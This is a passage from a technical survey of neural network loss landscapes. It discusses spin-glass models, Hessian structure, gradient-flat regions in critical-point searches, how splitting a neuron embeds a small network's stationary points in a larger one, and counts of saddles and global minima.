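When Λ is large, the function has a barrier at −ΛE_∞, where E_∞ = 2√((N−1)/N). With overwhelming probability, every stationary point above the barrier is a saddle with many negative eigenvalues. Minima and saddles with only a few negative eigenvalues lie in a band between the barrier and the global minimum, and minima greatly outnumber saddles there. The lowest layer of the band contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one negative eigenvalue, and so on.

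With three weight matrices, the formulas give a global minimum of about −1.657Λ and a barrier of about −1.633Λ. Even the worst minima are then above the global minimum by at most about 1.5% of its distance from the average loss, which is zero. With ten matrices, the values are about −2.14Λ and −1.90Λ and the gap is 11%, so the guarantee that minima are nearly optimal weakens with depth.

The derivation needs seven assumptions. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether some of them could be dropped. According to *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, two of the seven carried the label "unrealistic":

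| Assumption | Labelled unrealistic |
|---|---|
| The inputs are Gaussian | No |
| Each path has its own independent input | Yes |
| Every path is active with the same probability | No |
| Whether a path is active does not depend on the inputs | Yes |
| A much smaller set of distinct weights gives nearly the same predictions | No |
| These distinct weights are spread evenly over the network | No |
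| The sum of the squared weights is fixed | No |

The assumption of separate inputs changes the network a great deal. With two hidden layers of 50 units and one output, each input coordinate starts 2,500 paths, and the model replaces the coordinate's single value with 2,500 independent ones. Kawaguchi also pointed out that the final formula for the loss doesn't contain the targets, so the loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Kawaguchi's own corollary for ReLU networks uses weaker versions of two of the assumptions.

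Choromanska and colleagues argued that real networks nevertheless behave like the model. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on small MNIST images, and found that the final test losses varied less in wider networks. For networks with up to 100 units, they also computed the Hessian at the end of training, treating eigenvalues with absolute values below 0.001 as zero. Every solution was either a minimum or a saddle with about 1% negative eigenvalues. These results fit the model, but they describe only the low-loss points where training ended, so they provide no direct evidence about high-loss stationary points.

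In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the calculation beyond ReLUs but called the original model's assumptions "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin glasses as simplified landscapes for studying gradient descent and no longer tries to derive them from networks.

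### Why network Hessians are not random matrices

The Hessian of a network has a structure that can produce some of the same patterns without any randomness. For a network f with one output and errors e_i = f(x_i) − y_i, the Hessian of the squared loss is

H = Σ_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ + Σ_i e_i∇²f(x_i).

As in linear networks, negative curvature can come only from the part of the Hessian that contains the errors, and that part shrinks as the fit improves. Points with low loss can therefore have only weak negative curvature, provided the second derivatives of the output are not too large. Explaining this part of the relation between loss and curvature does not require a Gaussian random field.

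The formula also helps explain the peak at zero. With m training examples, the sum of gradient products has rank at most m. If a network with 10,000 weights fits 1,000 examples exactly, at least 9,000 of its Hessian eigenvalues are zero. Symmetries add more flat directions. In a ReLU network, for example, the output stays the same if a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of explanation to eigenvalues that are small but not zero.

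Zero eigenvalues undermine the coin-toss argument because they have no sign, so counting signs cannot distinguish minima from non-strict saddles. We also cannot count stationary points individually when they form continuous sets, such as the flat regions where a ReLU is inactive on every example.

### Searches that stop too early

Zero eigenvalues also affect the numerical evidence. Newton's method looks for a step that makes the gradient zero, but if the Hessian maps the gradient itself to zero, the method can stall although the loss still has a slope. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call such places gradient-flat. A one-variable version of their example is

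h(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x.

A function with slope x³ − 6x + 9 has only one stationary point, at x = −3. But the slope has a local minimum at x = √2, where it is about 3.3. A search that starts at x = 3 and accepts only small steps that reduce the slope will settle near √2, which is not a stationary point.

Frye and colleagues first checked their search method on a linear autoencoder, for which Baldi and Hornik's theorem gives the correct answer. The method found true stationary points and recovered the right relation between loss and negative curvature when they required a squared gradient length below 10⁻¹⁰. When they stopped searches at 10⁻², the relation was far from correct. The searches no longer converged properly when they used a nonlinear activation function with the same architecture and data.

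They then ran 100 searches on a small autoencoder with two hidden layers, using 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 steps, 14% of the searches had met the strict limit and probably reached stationary points. Another 28% had ended in gradient-flat regions, and the remaining 58% had reached neither. In 99 of the 100 searches, the method passed through a point where at least half of the gradient lay in directions that the Hessian maps almost to zero.

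When Frye and colleagues plotted the most gradient-flat point from each search, they obtained a curve very similar to the one Dauphin and colleagues had reported, but most of these points were not stationary. The few that probably were stationary did not follow the curve. They had the same loss as a network with all weights zero, yet only a small share of their Hessian eigenvalues were negative.

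Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient was at the points they found, so we cannot tell how many were stationary. Their curve may still describe curvature where the gradient is small, but it is not reliable evidence about saddles. Frye and colleagues did not refute the idea that poor local minima are rare, but in a further test with 50 randomly labelled images, they found one in a network with more weights than were needed to fit the data.

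### What later measurements support

Most later studies measure the Hessian during training or at its end. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, found mainly positive eigenvalues across a range of optimisers and data sets, and mainly negative ones only after outside manipulation of the gradients. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that the smallest eigenvalues at the end of training were close to zero, although one tested method, A-SAM, sometimes stopped at a clear saddle. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues in language models with up to 100 billion parameters, so network size no longer prevents such measurements.

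These studies show that training usually reaches regions with little negative curvature, but they do not sample the high-loss stationary points that the statistical argument concerns. A large-scale test would need a search method that works when the Hessian has many zero eigenvalues. *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* (2026) studies one such method, but applies it only to a small network whose saddles form a five-dimensional set. The Hessian there has five negative, five zero and eight positive eigenvalues.

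Some theoretical work also addresses losses that depend on data. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) analyses phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases. The stationary points concentrate in a band of loss values, and the Hessian at these points typically has a small but nonzero share of negative eigenvalues. This supports part of the random-landscape picture for a problem with real targets, though the model is much simpler than a deep network.

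### The exact reason in linear networks

Dauphin and colleagues cited Baldi and Hornik's theorem as consistent with the statistical picture, but the theorem holds for a different reason. In a linear network with one hidden layer, a stationary point above the global minimum is a saddle because replacing an eigenvector with a better one, or adding a missing one, lowers the loss. This is true of every such point, even in a network with only two weights.

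Saddles with higher loss in linear networks also don't always have more negative eigenvalues. With three or more weight matrices and nonzero XYᵀ, the all-zero point has the highest loss of any stationary point, but it is a non-strict saddle, meaning its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. On a plot of loss against negative curvature, it would look like a local minimum with very high loss.

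## What happens to a small network's minimum when a neuron is added?

We can locate some stationary points of nonlinear networks exactly, because they come from smaller networks. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that when a network gains a hidden neuron, each stationary point of the smaller network becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one. The network computes the same function at every point on the line. If the original point was a minimum, the line may contain only saddles or both saddles and local minima.

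### Adding a neuron without changing the function

Fukumizu and Amari study networks with one hidden layer and one output. With H − 1 neurons, such a network computes

f(x) = v_0 + Σ_j v_jσ(w_j·x),

where w_j contains the input weights of neuron j, v_j is its output weight and σ is tanh. The input x has an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so w_j includes a constant term. An embedding places these weights in the weight space of a network with H neurons without changing f. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, distinguish three basic embeddings:

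- Neuron splitting, which they call unit replication, gives the new neuron the same input weights u as an existing one. The two copies share the existing output weight v, as λv and (1 − λ)v.
- Inactive propagation gives the new neuron an output weight of zero. Its input weights can have any values.
- An inactive unit ignores the input, because its input weights are zero apart from the constant term. Its output weight can have any value, since v_0 can cancel the constant it adds.

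λ can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, λ = 3 gives the copies output weights of 3v and −2v. A 1992 theorem by Héctor Sussmann implies that a tanh network with one extra neuron has essentially no other way to compute f, provided that the smaller network has no redundant neurons. The only other changes that preserve f are reordering the neurons and reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights, which works because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u).

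### Why splitting gives a line of stationary points

Let e_i be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. For the squared loss with the factor ½, this is the error f(x_i) − y_i. At a stationary point of the small network, the derivatives for v_0, v and u are all zero:

Σ_i e_i = 0, Σ_i e_iσ(u·x_i) = 0 and vΣ_i e_iσ′(u·x_i)x_i = 0.

Splitting the neuron leaves the function unchanged, so the e_i stay the same. The derivative with respect to each copy's output weight is the middle sum. The derivatives with respect to the copies' input weights are λ and 1 − λ times the last expression. These derivatives are all zero for every λ, as Theorem 1 states. As λ varies, only the two output weights change, and their sum stays v, so the stationary points form a straight line.

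Inactive propagation usually doesn't give a stationary point. The derivative with respect to the new neuron's output weight is Σ_i e_iσ(w·x_i), where w contains its input weights, and this generally isn't zero for an arbitrary w. It is zero if every weight in w except the bias is zero, because σ(w·x_i) is then the same for every example and the e_i add up to zero. Theorem 2 covers these points, where the new neuron's activation doesn't depend on the input and its output weight is zero.

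Theorem 4 shows that these points are always saddles. The new neuron's output weight is zero, so changing its input weights slightly doesn't change the loss. After that change, the derivative for the output weight is generally not zero, so moving that weight one way lowers the loss and moving it the other way raises it. Points with higher and lower loss therefore lie arbitrarily close to the original one. Kawaguchi's Case III also relies on weight changes that leave the loss unchanged.

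### The test for a local minimum

Now suppose that the small network is at a local minimum and we split one of its neurons. To find out whether the result is still a local minimum, we have to let the copies become different. Let their output weights be λv and (1 − λ)v, and their input weights u + (1 − λ)δ and u − λδ, where δ is a small vector. Together they contribute

λvσ(u·x + (1 − λ)δ·x) + (1 − λ)vσ(u·x − λδ·x)

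to the output. The first-order changes are λ(1 − λ)vσ′(u·x)(δ·x) for one copy and minus the same amount for the other, so they cancel. The second-order changes add up to

½λ(1 − λ)vσ″(u·x)(δ·x)².

Multiplying this by e_i and summing over the examples gives the change in the loss,

½λ(1 − λ)δᵀAδ, with A = vΣ_i e_iσ″(u·x_i)x_ix_iᵀ.

This A is the matrix that Fukumizu and Amari call A₂. It depends only on the small network and the data. A symmetric matrix is positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive and negative definite if they are all negative. The sign of λ(1 − λ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside, so there are three cases:

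| Matrix A | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | Local minima | Saddles |
| Negative definite | Saddles | Local minima |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | Saddles | Saddles |

This is Theorem 3, which assumes that the small network's Hessian is positive definite at the minimum. This assumption lets us ignore simultaneous changes to the other weights. The first-order effect of δ cancels for any values of those weights, so the second-order change in the loss has no terms that mix δ with them. Any other small change either moves the point along the line, which leaves the loss constant, or corresponds to a change in the small network's weights, which raises the loss. The sign of λ(1 − λ)δᵀAδ therefore determines whether the point is a local minimum or a saddle point.

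The theorem holds for any smooth loss, and the calculation works for any smooth activation function. The calculation is inconclusive if A has a zero eigenvalue and its other eigenvalues all have the same sign.

At λ = 0 and λ = 1, one copy has zero output weight and the formula gives zero, but these points are still saddles. At λ = 0, for example, that copy's input weights can move from u to u + δ without changing the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to its output weight is then about δᵀAδ/(2v), so if δᵀAδ is not zero, a small change to the output weight can lower the loss. The decrease is third-order and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so the end points are non-strict saddles. The other saddles in the table are strict.

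If A is definite, the line contains both saddles and local minima. The loss is constant along the line and can be lowered from any of the saddles, so all the local minima on the line are spurious. Fukumizu and Amari described this as the first formal proof that such networks have local minima. Researchers had disagreed about whether local minima exist even for the exclusive-or problem, and Sontag and Sussmann's earlier counterexample used a network with no hidden units.

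### How minima and saddles can share a line

Petzka and Sminchisescu illustrate the geometry with the function x²(1 − y²), which is zero on the line x = 0. Moving off the line raises the function where y is between −1 and 1 and lowers it where y is below −1 or above 1. It is therefore possible to move along the line from a local minimum to a saddle without changing the function's value. With y = 2λ − 1, this is the same shape as ½λ(1 − λ)Aδ² when A is positive.

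The difference comes from the signs of the output weights. If λ is between 0 and 1, separating the copies replaces σ(u·x) with a weighted average of σ at two nearby points. This average can only be higher where σ is convex and lower where it is concave, so separating the copies can change the output on each example in only one direction. If A is positive definite, these changes raise the total loss whatever δ is. When one copy has a negative output weight, the changes reverse direction. The local minimum in Yun and colleagues' three-example network depends on the same effect. Theorem 3 does not cover that case because A has a zero eigenvalue.

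Fukumizu and Amari tested the theorem on a network with one input, two logistic neurons and no constant terms. They drew 100 inputs from a Gaussian distribution with variance 4 and set the targets to 2σ(x) − σ(4x) plus noise with variance 10⁻⁴. Fitting this function exactly takes two neurons. After 20,000 steps of gradient descent, the best single neuron had an output weight of 0.984 and an input weight of 0.475, and A was 1.910. With one input and no constant term, A is a single number, and because it is not zero, the line must contain local minima.

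Splitting this neuron gives the following points, which all compute the same function:

| λ | Output weights | λ(1 − λ)A | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.492, 0.492 | 0.48 | Local minimum |
| 0.9 | 0.886, 0.098 | 0.17 | Local minimum |
| 1 | 0.984, 0 | 0 | Non-strict saddle |
| 1.5 | 1.476, −0.492 | −1.43 | Strict saddle |
| 2 | 1.968, −0.984 | −3.82 | Strict saddle |

At λ = 2, the output weights are already close to the target's values of 2 and −1, and only the input weights still need to separate. At λ = 0.5, both output weights are positive, and no small change can lower the loss. Fukumizu and Amari checked this numerically by computing the loss at a million random points around that point, and it was higher at all of them.

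### Plateaus under noisy updates

Fukumizu and Amari proposed that these lines cause plateaus, in which the loss hardly falls for a long time and then drops suddenly. Gradient descent on the full loss moves nearby weights to the segment of local minima, where they stay. Online learning instead updates the weights after each example. The derivatives for all the examples add up to zero on the line, but those for a single example usually don't, so the weights keep moving. According to Fukumizu and Amari, the weights move randomly along the segment until they reach the saddles, where they escape. This takes a long time because a random walk covers distance slowly.

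In *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) call such a line a Milnor attractor, a set that draws in many nearby starting points even though the weights can leave it in some places. They add that a larger step size may not help, because weights that jump off the line can return to it. They recommend the natural gradient method, which takes larger steps in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the output, including the direction that separates the copies near the line.

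The formula for the loss suggests that the wandering isn't purely random. While the copies have the same input weights, every example changes their output weights by the same amount, so the difference between the output weights can change only after noise has separated the input weights. If A is positive definite, the loss for a given separation δ is highest at λ = ½ and decreases towards both ends of the segment. The average gradient therefore pushes the weights towards the nearer end, and from there to the saddles.

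To produce a plateau, Fukumizu and Amari used a tanh network with two inputs, three neurons and no constant terms. The targets came from a network of the same size, with output weights of 1 and input weights of (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0.5, 0), so an exact fit was possible. The 100 inputs were Gaussian, with variance 25 in each coordinate. They first trained networks with two neurons, for which the matrix A often had one positive and one negative eigenvalue but was definite for some data sets and starting weights.

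They split a neuron in one of these definite cases and started online learning close to the resulting local minimum, cycling through the examples. The loss stayed nearly level until about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply. The input weights of the two copies stayed close to the original neuron's during the plateau and suddenly moved away at its end. The simulation shows that such a minimum can delay training for a long time, but not that training from random weights would reach one, since this run started next to the minimum.

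### A later check, and the effect of constant terms

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues checked the prediction with accurate simulations of gradient flow. They trained a network with two neurons and no constant terms on a function of two inputs, then split one neuron at various values of λ. From each point they moved the weights by 10⁻⁷ along the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The line was stable between λ = 0 and λ = 1. Outside this segment, the weights left the line and reached other minima.

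Training from random weights sometimes ended on such segments in networks without constant terms. When Martinelli and colleagues added constant terms, the stable segments almost disappeared. A constant term gives the matrix A an extra row and column, so one more eigenvalue must have the same sign as the others for a segment to be stable. Both of the 1999 simulations left these terms out, which made local minima easier to find.

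Weights that leave the line don't always settle at a finite point. In one case that started at λ = 1.5, λ kept growing while the loss fell extremely slowly. The weights followed a channel parallel to the line, along which the two neurons' input weights become equal and their output weights go to plus and minus infinity.

### More copies, outputs and layers

Fukumizu and colleagues extended the test to more than two copies. If the copies have output weights λ_jv, where the λ_j add up to 1, and input weights u + δ_j with Σ_j λ_jδ_j = 0, the loss changes by

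½Σ_j λ_jδ_jᵀAδ_j.

With one output and a positive definite A, the point is a local minimum if every λ_j is positive and a saddle if any is negative. If A is negative definite, the point is a local minimum when exactly one λ_j is positive and the rest are negative, and a saddle when two or more are positive.

Having several outputs makes a bigger difference. The output weight v and the derivatives e_i are then vectors, with one entry for each output. As well as separating the input weights of two copies, we can add a small vector ξ to the output weights of one and subtract it from those of the other. To second order, the loss changes by

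ξᵀFδ + ½λ(1 − λ)δᵀAδ, with F = Σ_i e_iσ′(u·x_i)x_iᵀ,

where A now contains v·e_i in place of ve_i. If F is not zero, we can choose ξ and δ so that the first term is negative, and then make ξ large enough compared with δ for it to outweigh the second. Every point on the line is then a strict saddle, even if A is positive definite. Kawaguchi's Lemma 4.4 uses the same kind of argument.

With one output, F is always zero at these points, because stationarity gives vF = 0 and v is a nonzero number. With several outputs, stationarity gives only vᵀF = 0. For example, a network with 100 inputs, a constant term and 10 outputs has an F with 1,010 entries, but stationarity for u gives only 101 equations. F would therefore be zero only by coincidence or because of some special structure. Fukumizu and Amari had already said that the line consists of saddles when there are several outputs, but they did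 not state this condition.

The results also apply to any hidden layer of a deeper network. The outputs of the layer below replace x, and the neurons in the layer above replace the network's outputs. Splitting a neuron still gives a stationary point because the other layers receive the same signals and backpropagation returns the same derivatives.

Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that if the small network's minimum is isolated and A is definite, splitting gives a segment of local minima exactly when F = 0. They argue that wide layers rarely meet this condition, so most splits in deep networks should produce saddles. A layer that feeds into a single neuron is an exception, because F is zero there for the same reason as with one output.

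They used this exception to construct a spurious local minimum in a network with two hidden layers. They trained a network with one neuron in each hidden layer and found a local minimum with a loss of 4.817 on 20 examples. They then added 20 copies of the first layer's neuron while the second layer still had only one neuron, and afterwards added 20 copies of the second layer's neuron. The enlarged network could fit the data exactly, but none of the 5,000 random directions they tried lowered the loss.

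### Why ReLU networks are different

For a ReLU, σ″ is zero except at the kink, where it does not exist, so A is zero if no training example puts the neuron's input exactly at the kink. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that splitting a ReLU neuron at a minimum gives a saddle if F is not zero. F can be nonzero only if the network has several outputs.

With one output, the split point is a local minimum for every λ. After any small enough change, both copies are still active on the same examples as the original neuron. On those examples, they together contribute (v_1w_1 + v_2w_2)·x, where v_1 and v_2 are their output weights and w_1 and w_2 their input weights. The original neuron could make the same contribution after a small change to its input weights. Close to the split point, the larger network can therefore produce only those outputs on the training data that the smaller one can produce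 close to its minimum.

Adding an inactive neuron preserves a local minimum, however many outputs the network has. A new ReLU is inactive if its constant term is so negative that its input is below zero on every training example. Its output is then zero and stays zero after any small change to its weights. Near this point, the loss depends only on the small network's weights, just as it did before, so a local minimum stays a local minimum. The loss is flat in every direction that changes only the new neuron's weights. The spurious local minima of the earlier one-unit ReLU network are the simplest case, since they come from adding an inactive neuron to a network with none.

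A tanh neuron cannot be inactive in this way. Its output is zero if all its input weights are zero, but almost any small change to them makes it respond to the input. Such a point is usually not stationary unless the neuron's output weight is also zero, in which case it is a saddle by Theorem 4.

Adding neurons to a ReLU network never completely removes a spurious local minimum, because the minimum remains at the points where the new neurons are inactive. Training can reach those points only if the new neurons become inactive on every example.

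### Minima with zero loss

None of these embeddings can turn an exact fit into a saddle. The squared loss is never negative, so a point with zero loss is a global minimum however many neurons the network has. A and F are both zero at such a point, because every term in them contains an e_i and every e_i is zero. Fukumizu and colleagues allow for a positive definite A in this case, but that is impossible with the squared loss. Separating the copies of a smooth neuron changes the outputs only at second order, and the loss is the square of that change, so it can rise only at fourth order. The proof of Theorem 4 also fails, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the silent neuron's output weight is zero whatever its input weights are.

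Around an exact fit, changing the input weights of an inactive ReLU neuron does not affect the loss, but changing those of an inactive tanh neuron with a nonzero output weight raises it at second order. Fukumizu and colleagues argue that the flatter minima of ReLU networks may help them predict well on new data.

Fukumizu and colleagues tested this on ten noisy examples with one input and one output, which tanh and ReLU networks could both fit exactly with five neurons. They added inactive neurons, perturbed all the weights with random noise and measured the error on new data, repeating this 1,000 times. The average error grew with the number of added neurons for tanh but not for ReLU. This is consistent with the difference in flatness, but they set the extra neurons by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether training leads to such minima.

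## What do embedded small networks do to the landscape of wide and deep ones?

Fukumizu and Amari's theorem is about adding one neuron to a network with one hidden layer. Repeating this step, in any layer, places the stationary points of many small networks in the weight space of one large network. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the general result, called the embedding principle, that the loss landscape of a network contains all the stationary points of every narrower network of the same depth.

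"Narrower" means no layer has more neurons than the matching layer of the large network. "Contains" means that an embedding sends each stationary point of the narrower network to a stationary point of the larger one that computes the same function. The principle holds for any training data, any differentiable loss and any differentiable activation function, and also for ReLU if we assign it a fixed slope at its kink.

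### Repeated splitting

The proof splits one neuron at a time. Splitting a neuron in any hidden layer keeps a stationary point stationary for every λ, so repeated splits can bring every layer to the required width.

In a convolutional network, we can split a channel, the group of units that share a filter, in the same way. Zhang and colleagues left open whether networks of different depths have a similar relation.

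When the copies are identical, a symmetry argument gives the same result. Swapping two neurons with equal input and output weights leaves the network unchanged, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to each neuron's weights. Gradient flow therefore keeps the neurons identical, as Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. If the loss cannot fall to first order while the two stay equal, the point is a stationary point of the full network. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) applies this principle to equivariant networks, whose weights are constrained so that the output follows a transformation of the input, such as a rotation. A minimum under these constraints is a stationary point of the larger, unconstrained network.

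### How many flat directions the extra neurons add

Each split introduces a free number λ, so adding K neurons turns one stationary point into a K-dimensional flat set of stationary points if the split neurons have nonzero output weights. For example, a stationary point of a two-neuron network gains at least 498 flat directions in a network with 500 neurons. These directions do not depend on the number of training examples, unlike the zero eigenvalues that appear because a network has more weights than data.

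In deeper networks, the set can be much larger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Principle*, allow each copy in one layer to divide its incoming weights differently among the copies in the layer below. If layer l gains K_l neurons, they estimate the dimension as

K + Σ_l K_l K_{l−1}.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, one output and one neuron in each of two hidden layers, and both hidden layers are enlarged to 21 neurons. The estimate is 40 + 20 × 20 = 440 dimensions, and a direct count gives the same number. Each of the 21 neurons in the second hidden layer has 21 incoming weights with a fixed sum, so 20 of them are free, which gives 420. The 21 output weights also have a fixed sum, which adds 20. The enlarged network has 547 weights, including constant terms, so a single point in the small network's weight space corresponds to a set with about four fifths as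 many dimensions as the enlarged network's whole weight space.

### From minimum to saddle

Zhang and colleagues tested how splitting a neuron changes the Hessian. They trained a tanh network with two hidden neurons on a regression problem with one input, until the absolute values of the loss's derivatives added up to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The Hessian had only positive eigenvalues, so the point was a minimum. They then split one neuron into two equal copies, and into three. They did the same on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, where the starting point was already a saddle.

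| Hidden neurons | Negative eigenvalues, regression | Negative eigenvalues, Iris |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 |

Each extra neuron also added one zero eigenvalue, as the theory predicts.

Fukumizu and Amari's matrix A explains the regular increase in the number of escape directions in the regression problem. With one output, splitting a unit equally into k copies turns each eigenvalue μ of A into k − 1 eigenvalues of the Hessian, each equal to μ/k. The numbers in the table imply that A had one negative eigenvalue, which gave one escape direction with two copies and two with three.

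*Embedding Principle* proves that the numbers of negative, zero and positive Hessian eigenvalues never decrease under the embeddings it studies. A strict saddle therefore stays a strict saddle in every wider network. The paper calls stationary points "truly bad" if they never become strict saddles, however much the network grows, and raises the question of which points these are.

Its argument uses a network three times as wide, made of three copies of the small one. The copies share the output's constant term, and the third has its output weights reversed, so their outputs combine as f + f − f = f. Two kinds of change cancel to first order:

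- If the first copy's weights change by δ and the second's by −δ, the output changes by δᵀ∇²f δ.
- If the first two copies' weights each change by δ/2 and the third's by δ, the output changes by −¼δᵀ∇²f δ.

The two changes have opposite signs. When we multiply them by the errors e_i and sum over the examples, one of them lowers the loss at second order unless δᵀ(Σ_i e_i∇²f(x_i))δ is zero. A truly bad point must therefore have Σ_i e_i∇²f(x_i) = 0, so the part of the Hessian containing the errors is zero. This happens at an exact fit, where every error is zero. It also happens in a ReLU network whose only hidden unit is inactive on every example, so the condition does not exclude all spurious minima.

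For most other stationary points, the result guarantees that at least one embedding in a wider network is a strict saddle, but not that every embedding is.

### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

Training could avoid all these embedded points. To check whether it does, Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network with 500 hidden neurons on 50 data points with one input, starting from small random weights. The loss fell, stayed nearly level for a while and then fell again. While the loss was nearly level, the network's output was very close to the best fit of a single-neuron network. At the end of training, the output was close to the best fit of a three-neuron network, which passed through all the data.

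The matching functions suggest that training passed near an embedded saddle, but they do not prove it, because many weight settings compute almost the same function and only some of them are close to stationary points. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues examined the neurons themselves. They trained a network with 400 ReLUs on 1,000 MNIST images, again from small weights, and stopped at a point where the loss was falling very slowly. They then removed neurons with very small weights and sorted the rest into 58 groups whose input weights pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

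They kept one randomly chosen neuron from each group and gave it the group's combined output weight, adjusted for the lengths of the input-weight vectors. After a few more training steps, the 58-neuron network stalled at the same loss as the original. The two networks made the same prediction on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images.

This is good evidence that the wide network was using far fewer than 400 distinct neurons. It only approximately matches an exactly embedded point, since a cosine similarity of 0.9 allows two neurons to differ by about 26 degrees, and the smaller network needed some retraining. The 98.5% measures agreement between the networks, not their accuracy. Both experiments used small starting weights, which make it easier for neurons to align before they grow.

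### Counting saddles and global minima

Şimşek and colleagues count the places where these embedded points occur in wide networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Let r* be the smallest number of neurons that can fit the data exactly, and suppose the exact fit is unique apart from the order of the neurons.

To embed a stationary point of a network with r neurons in one with m neurons, we make each of the m neurons a copy of one of the r originals and use every original at least once. The number of ways to do this is

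G(r, m) = Σ_{i=1}^{r} (−1)^{r−i} C(r, i) i^m,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. Each assignment gives a separate flat set, within which the copies can share their output weights in different proportions.

When the network fits the data exactly, some neurons can also be idle, because their output weights are zero or because several neurons with the same input weights cancel out. Such arrangements aren't generally stationary at a point with nonzero errors. Counting them makes the number of flat sets of global minima, T(r*, m), larger than G(r*, m) whenever m is greater than r*.

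Suppose that r* = 3 and the network has four neurons. A stationary point of the two-neuron network gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 sets, since each neuron can copy either original but all four cannot copy the same one. For the global minima, there are 36 arrangements with one original duplicated and 24 with an idle neuron, or 60 in total. The formulas give these numbers for other widths:

| Neurons m | Sets from one two-neuron stationary point | Sets of global minima |
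|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 60 |
| 5 | 30 | 450 |
| 6 | 62 | 3,120 |

When r* is large and the network is only slightly wider, stationary points of narrower networks can give more sets than the global minimum does. With one extra neuron, each stationary point of the network with r* − 1 neurons gives 1.75 times as many sets as the global minimum if r* = 10, and about 24 times as many if r* = 100. Stationary points of still narrower networks add more. As m grows, however, the global minimum gives more sets, because there are roughly r^m ways to copy r neurons and r* is larger than r. In networks with several hidden layers of equal width, the ratio for one layer is raised to the power of the number of hidden layers, so depth increases the imbalance in either case.

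These numbers are multipliers, so the total also depends on how many distinct stationary points the narrower networks have, which is generally unknown. Şimşek and colleagues call the embedded points saddles, but note that some sets may include local minima. A count of flat sets does not measure how many starting points lead to each one.

A network with exactly r* neurons has r*! separate global minima, one for each ordering of the neurons, and adding one neuron connects them all. To exchange two neurons, we first give the extra, idle neuron the input weights of one of them, then gradually transfer that neuron's output weight to it. The old neuron is now idle and can replace the next one in the same way. The network's function stays the same throughout. In a deeper network, one extra neuron in every hidden layer is enough to connect the minima.

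### Local minima at any width

Petzka and Sminchisescu showed that embedding can also carry a spurious local minimum into a deep network of any width. This disproved a conjecture in *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* that every local minimum is global in the very wide networks studied there.

The construction splits the same neuron repeatedly, with λ between 0 and 1. After t splits, the matrix A for the remaining copy is (1 − λ)ᵗ times the original. If A was initially positive definite, it stays positive definite, and the test for a local minimum can succeed at every step. The splits add flat directions, but moving along them only redistributes weight between copies and does not lead to lower loss.

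Their example with two hidden layers nearly failed, because one of A's eigenvalues in the first hidden layer was only just positive (0.0004, compared with 0.0182 for the other). All the neurons in a layer also have the same input weights at the resulting minimum, which random starting weights would almost never produce. Starting the construction from a network with several different neurons makes the minimum harder to recognise, but A must then pass the test and F must vanish in a larger network.

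In very wide networks whose later layers never widen, Petzka and Sminchisescu's paths out of spurious minima lead to a global minimum. Such a path starts arbitrarily close to any weight setting, and the loss never rises along it. It starts after a tiny change to the weights that makes the wide layer's outputs linearly independent across the examples and gives the later weight matrices full rank. Changing the next layer's weights can then move the inputs to that layer's neurons along any desired path. Because the later layers do not widen, suitable changes to their weights let the network's output follow any desired path too. If z is the vector of current predictions and y the vector of targets, the output can follow the straight path z + t(y − z) as t goes from 0 to 1. The loss along this path is (1 − t)² times its starting value, so it falls steadily to zero.

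Gradient descent won't necessarily follow this path, which may require large, coordinated changes to many weights. Petzka and Sminchisescu conclude that the loss surface alone cannot explain why training succeeds. An explanation must also include the starting weights, the noise in the updates or the data.

### How often training stops on a split-neuron line

Martinelli and colleagues measured how often training from random weights reaches one of Fukumizu and Amari's segments of local minima. They trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a function of two inputs, using 100 runs for the smallest network and 1,600 for the largest.

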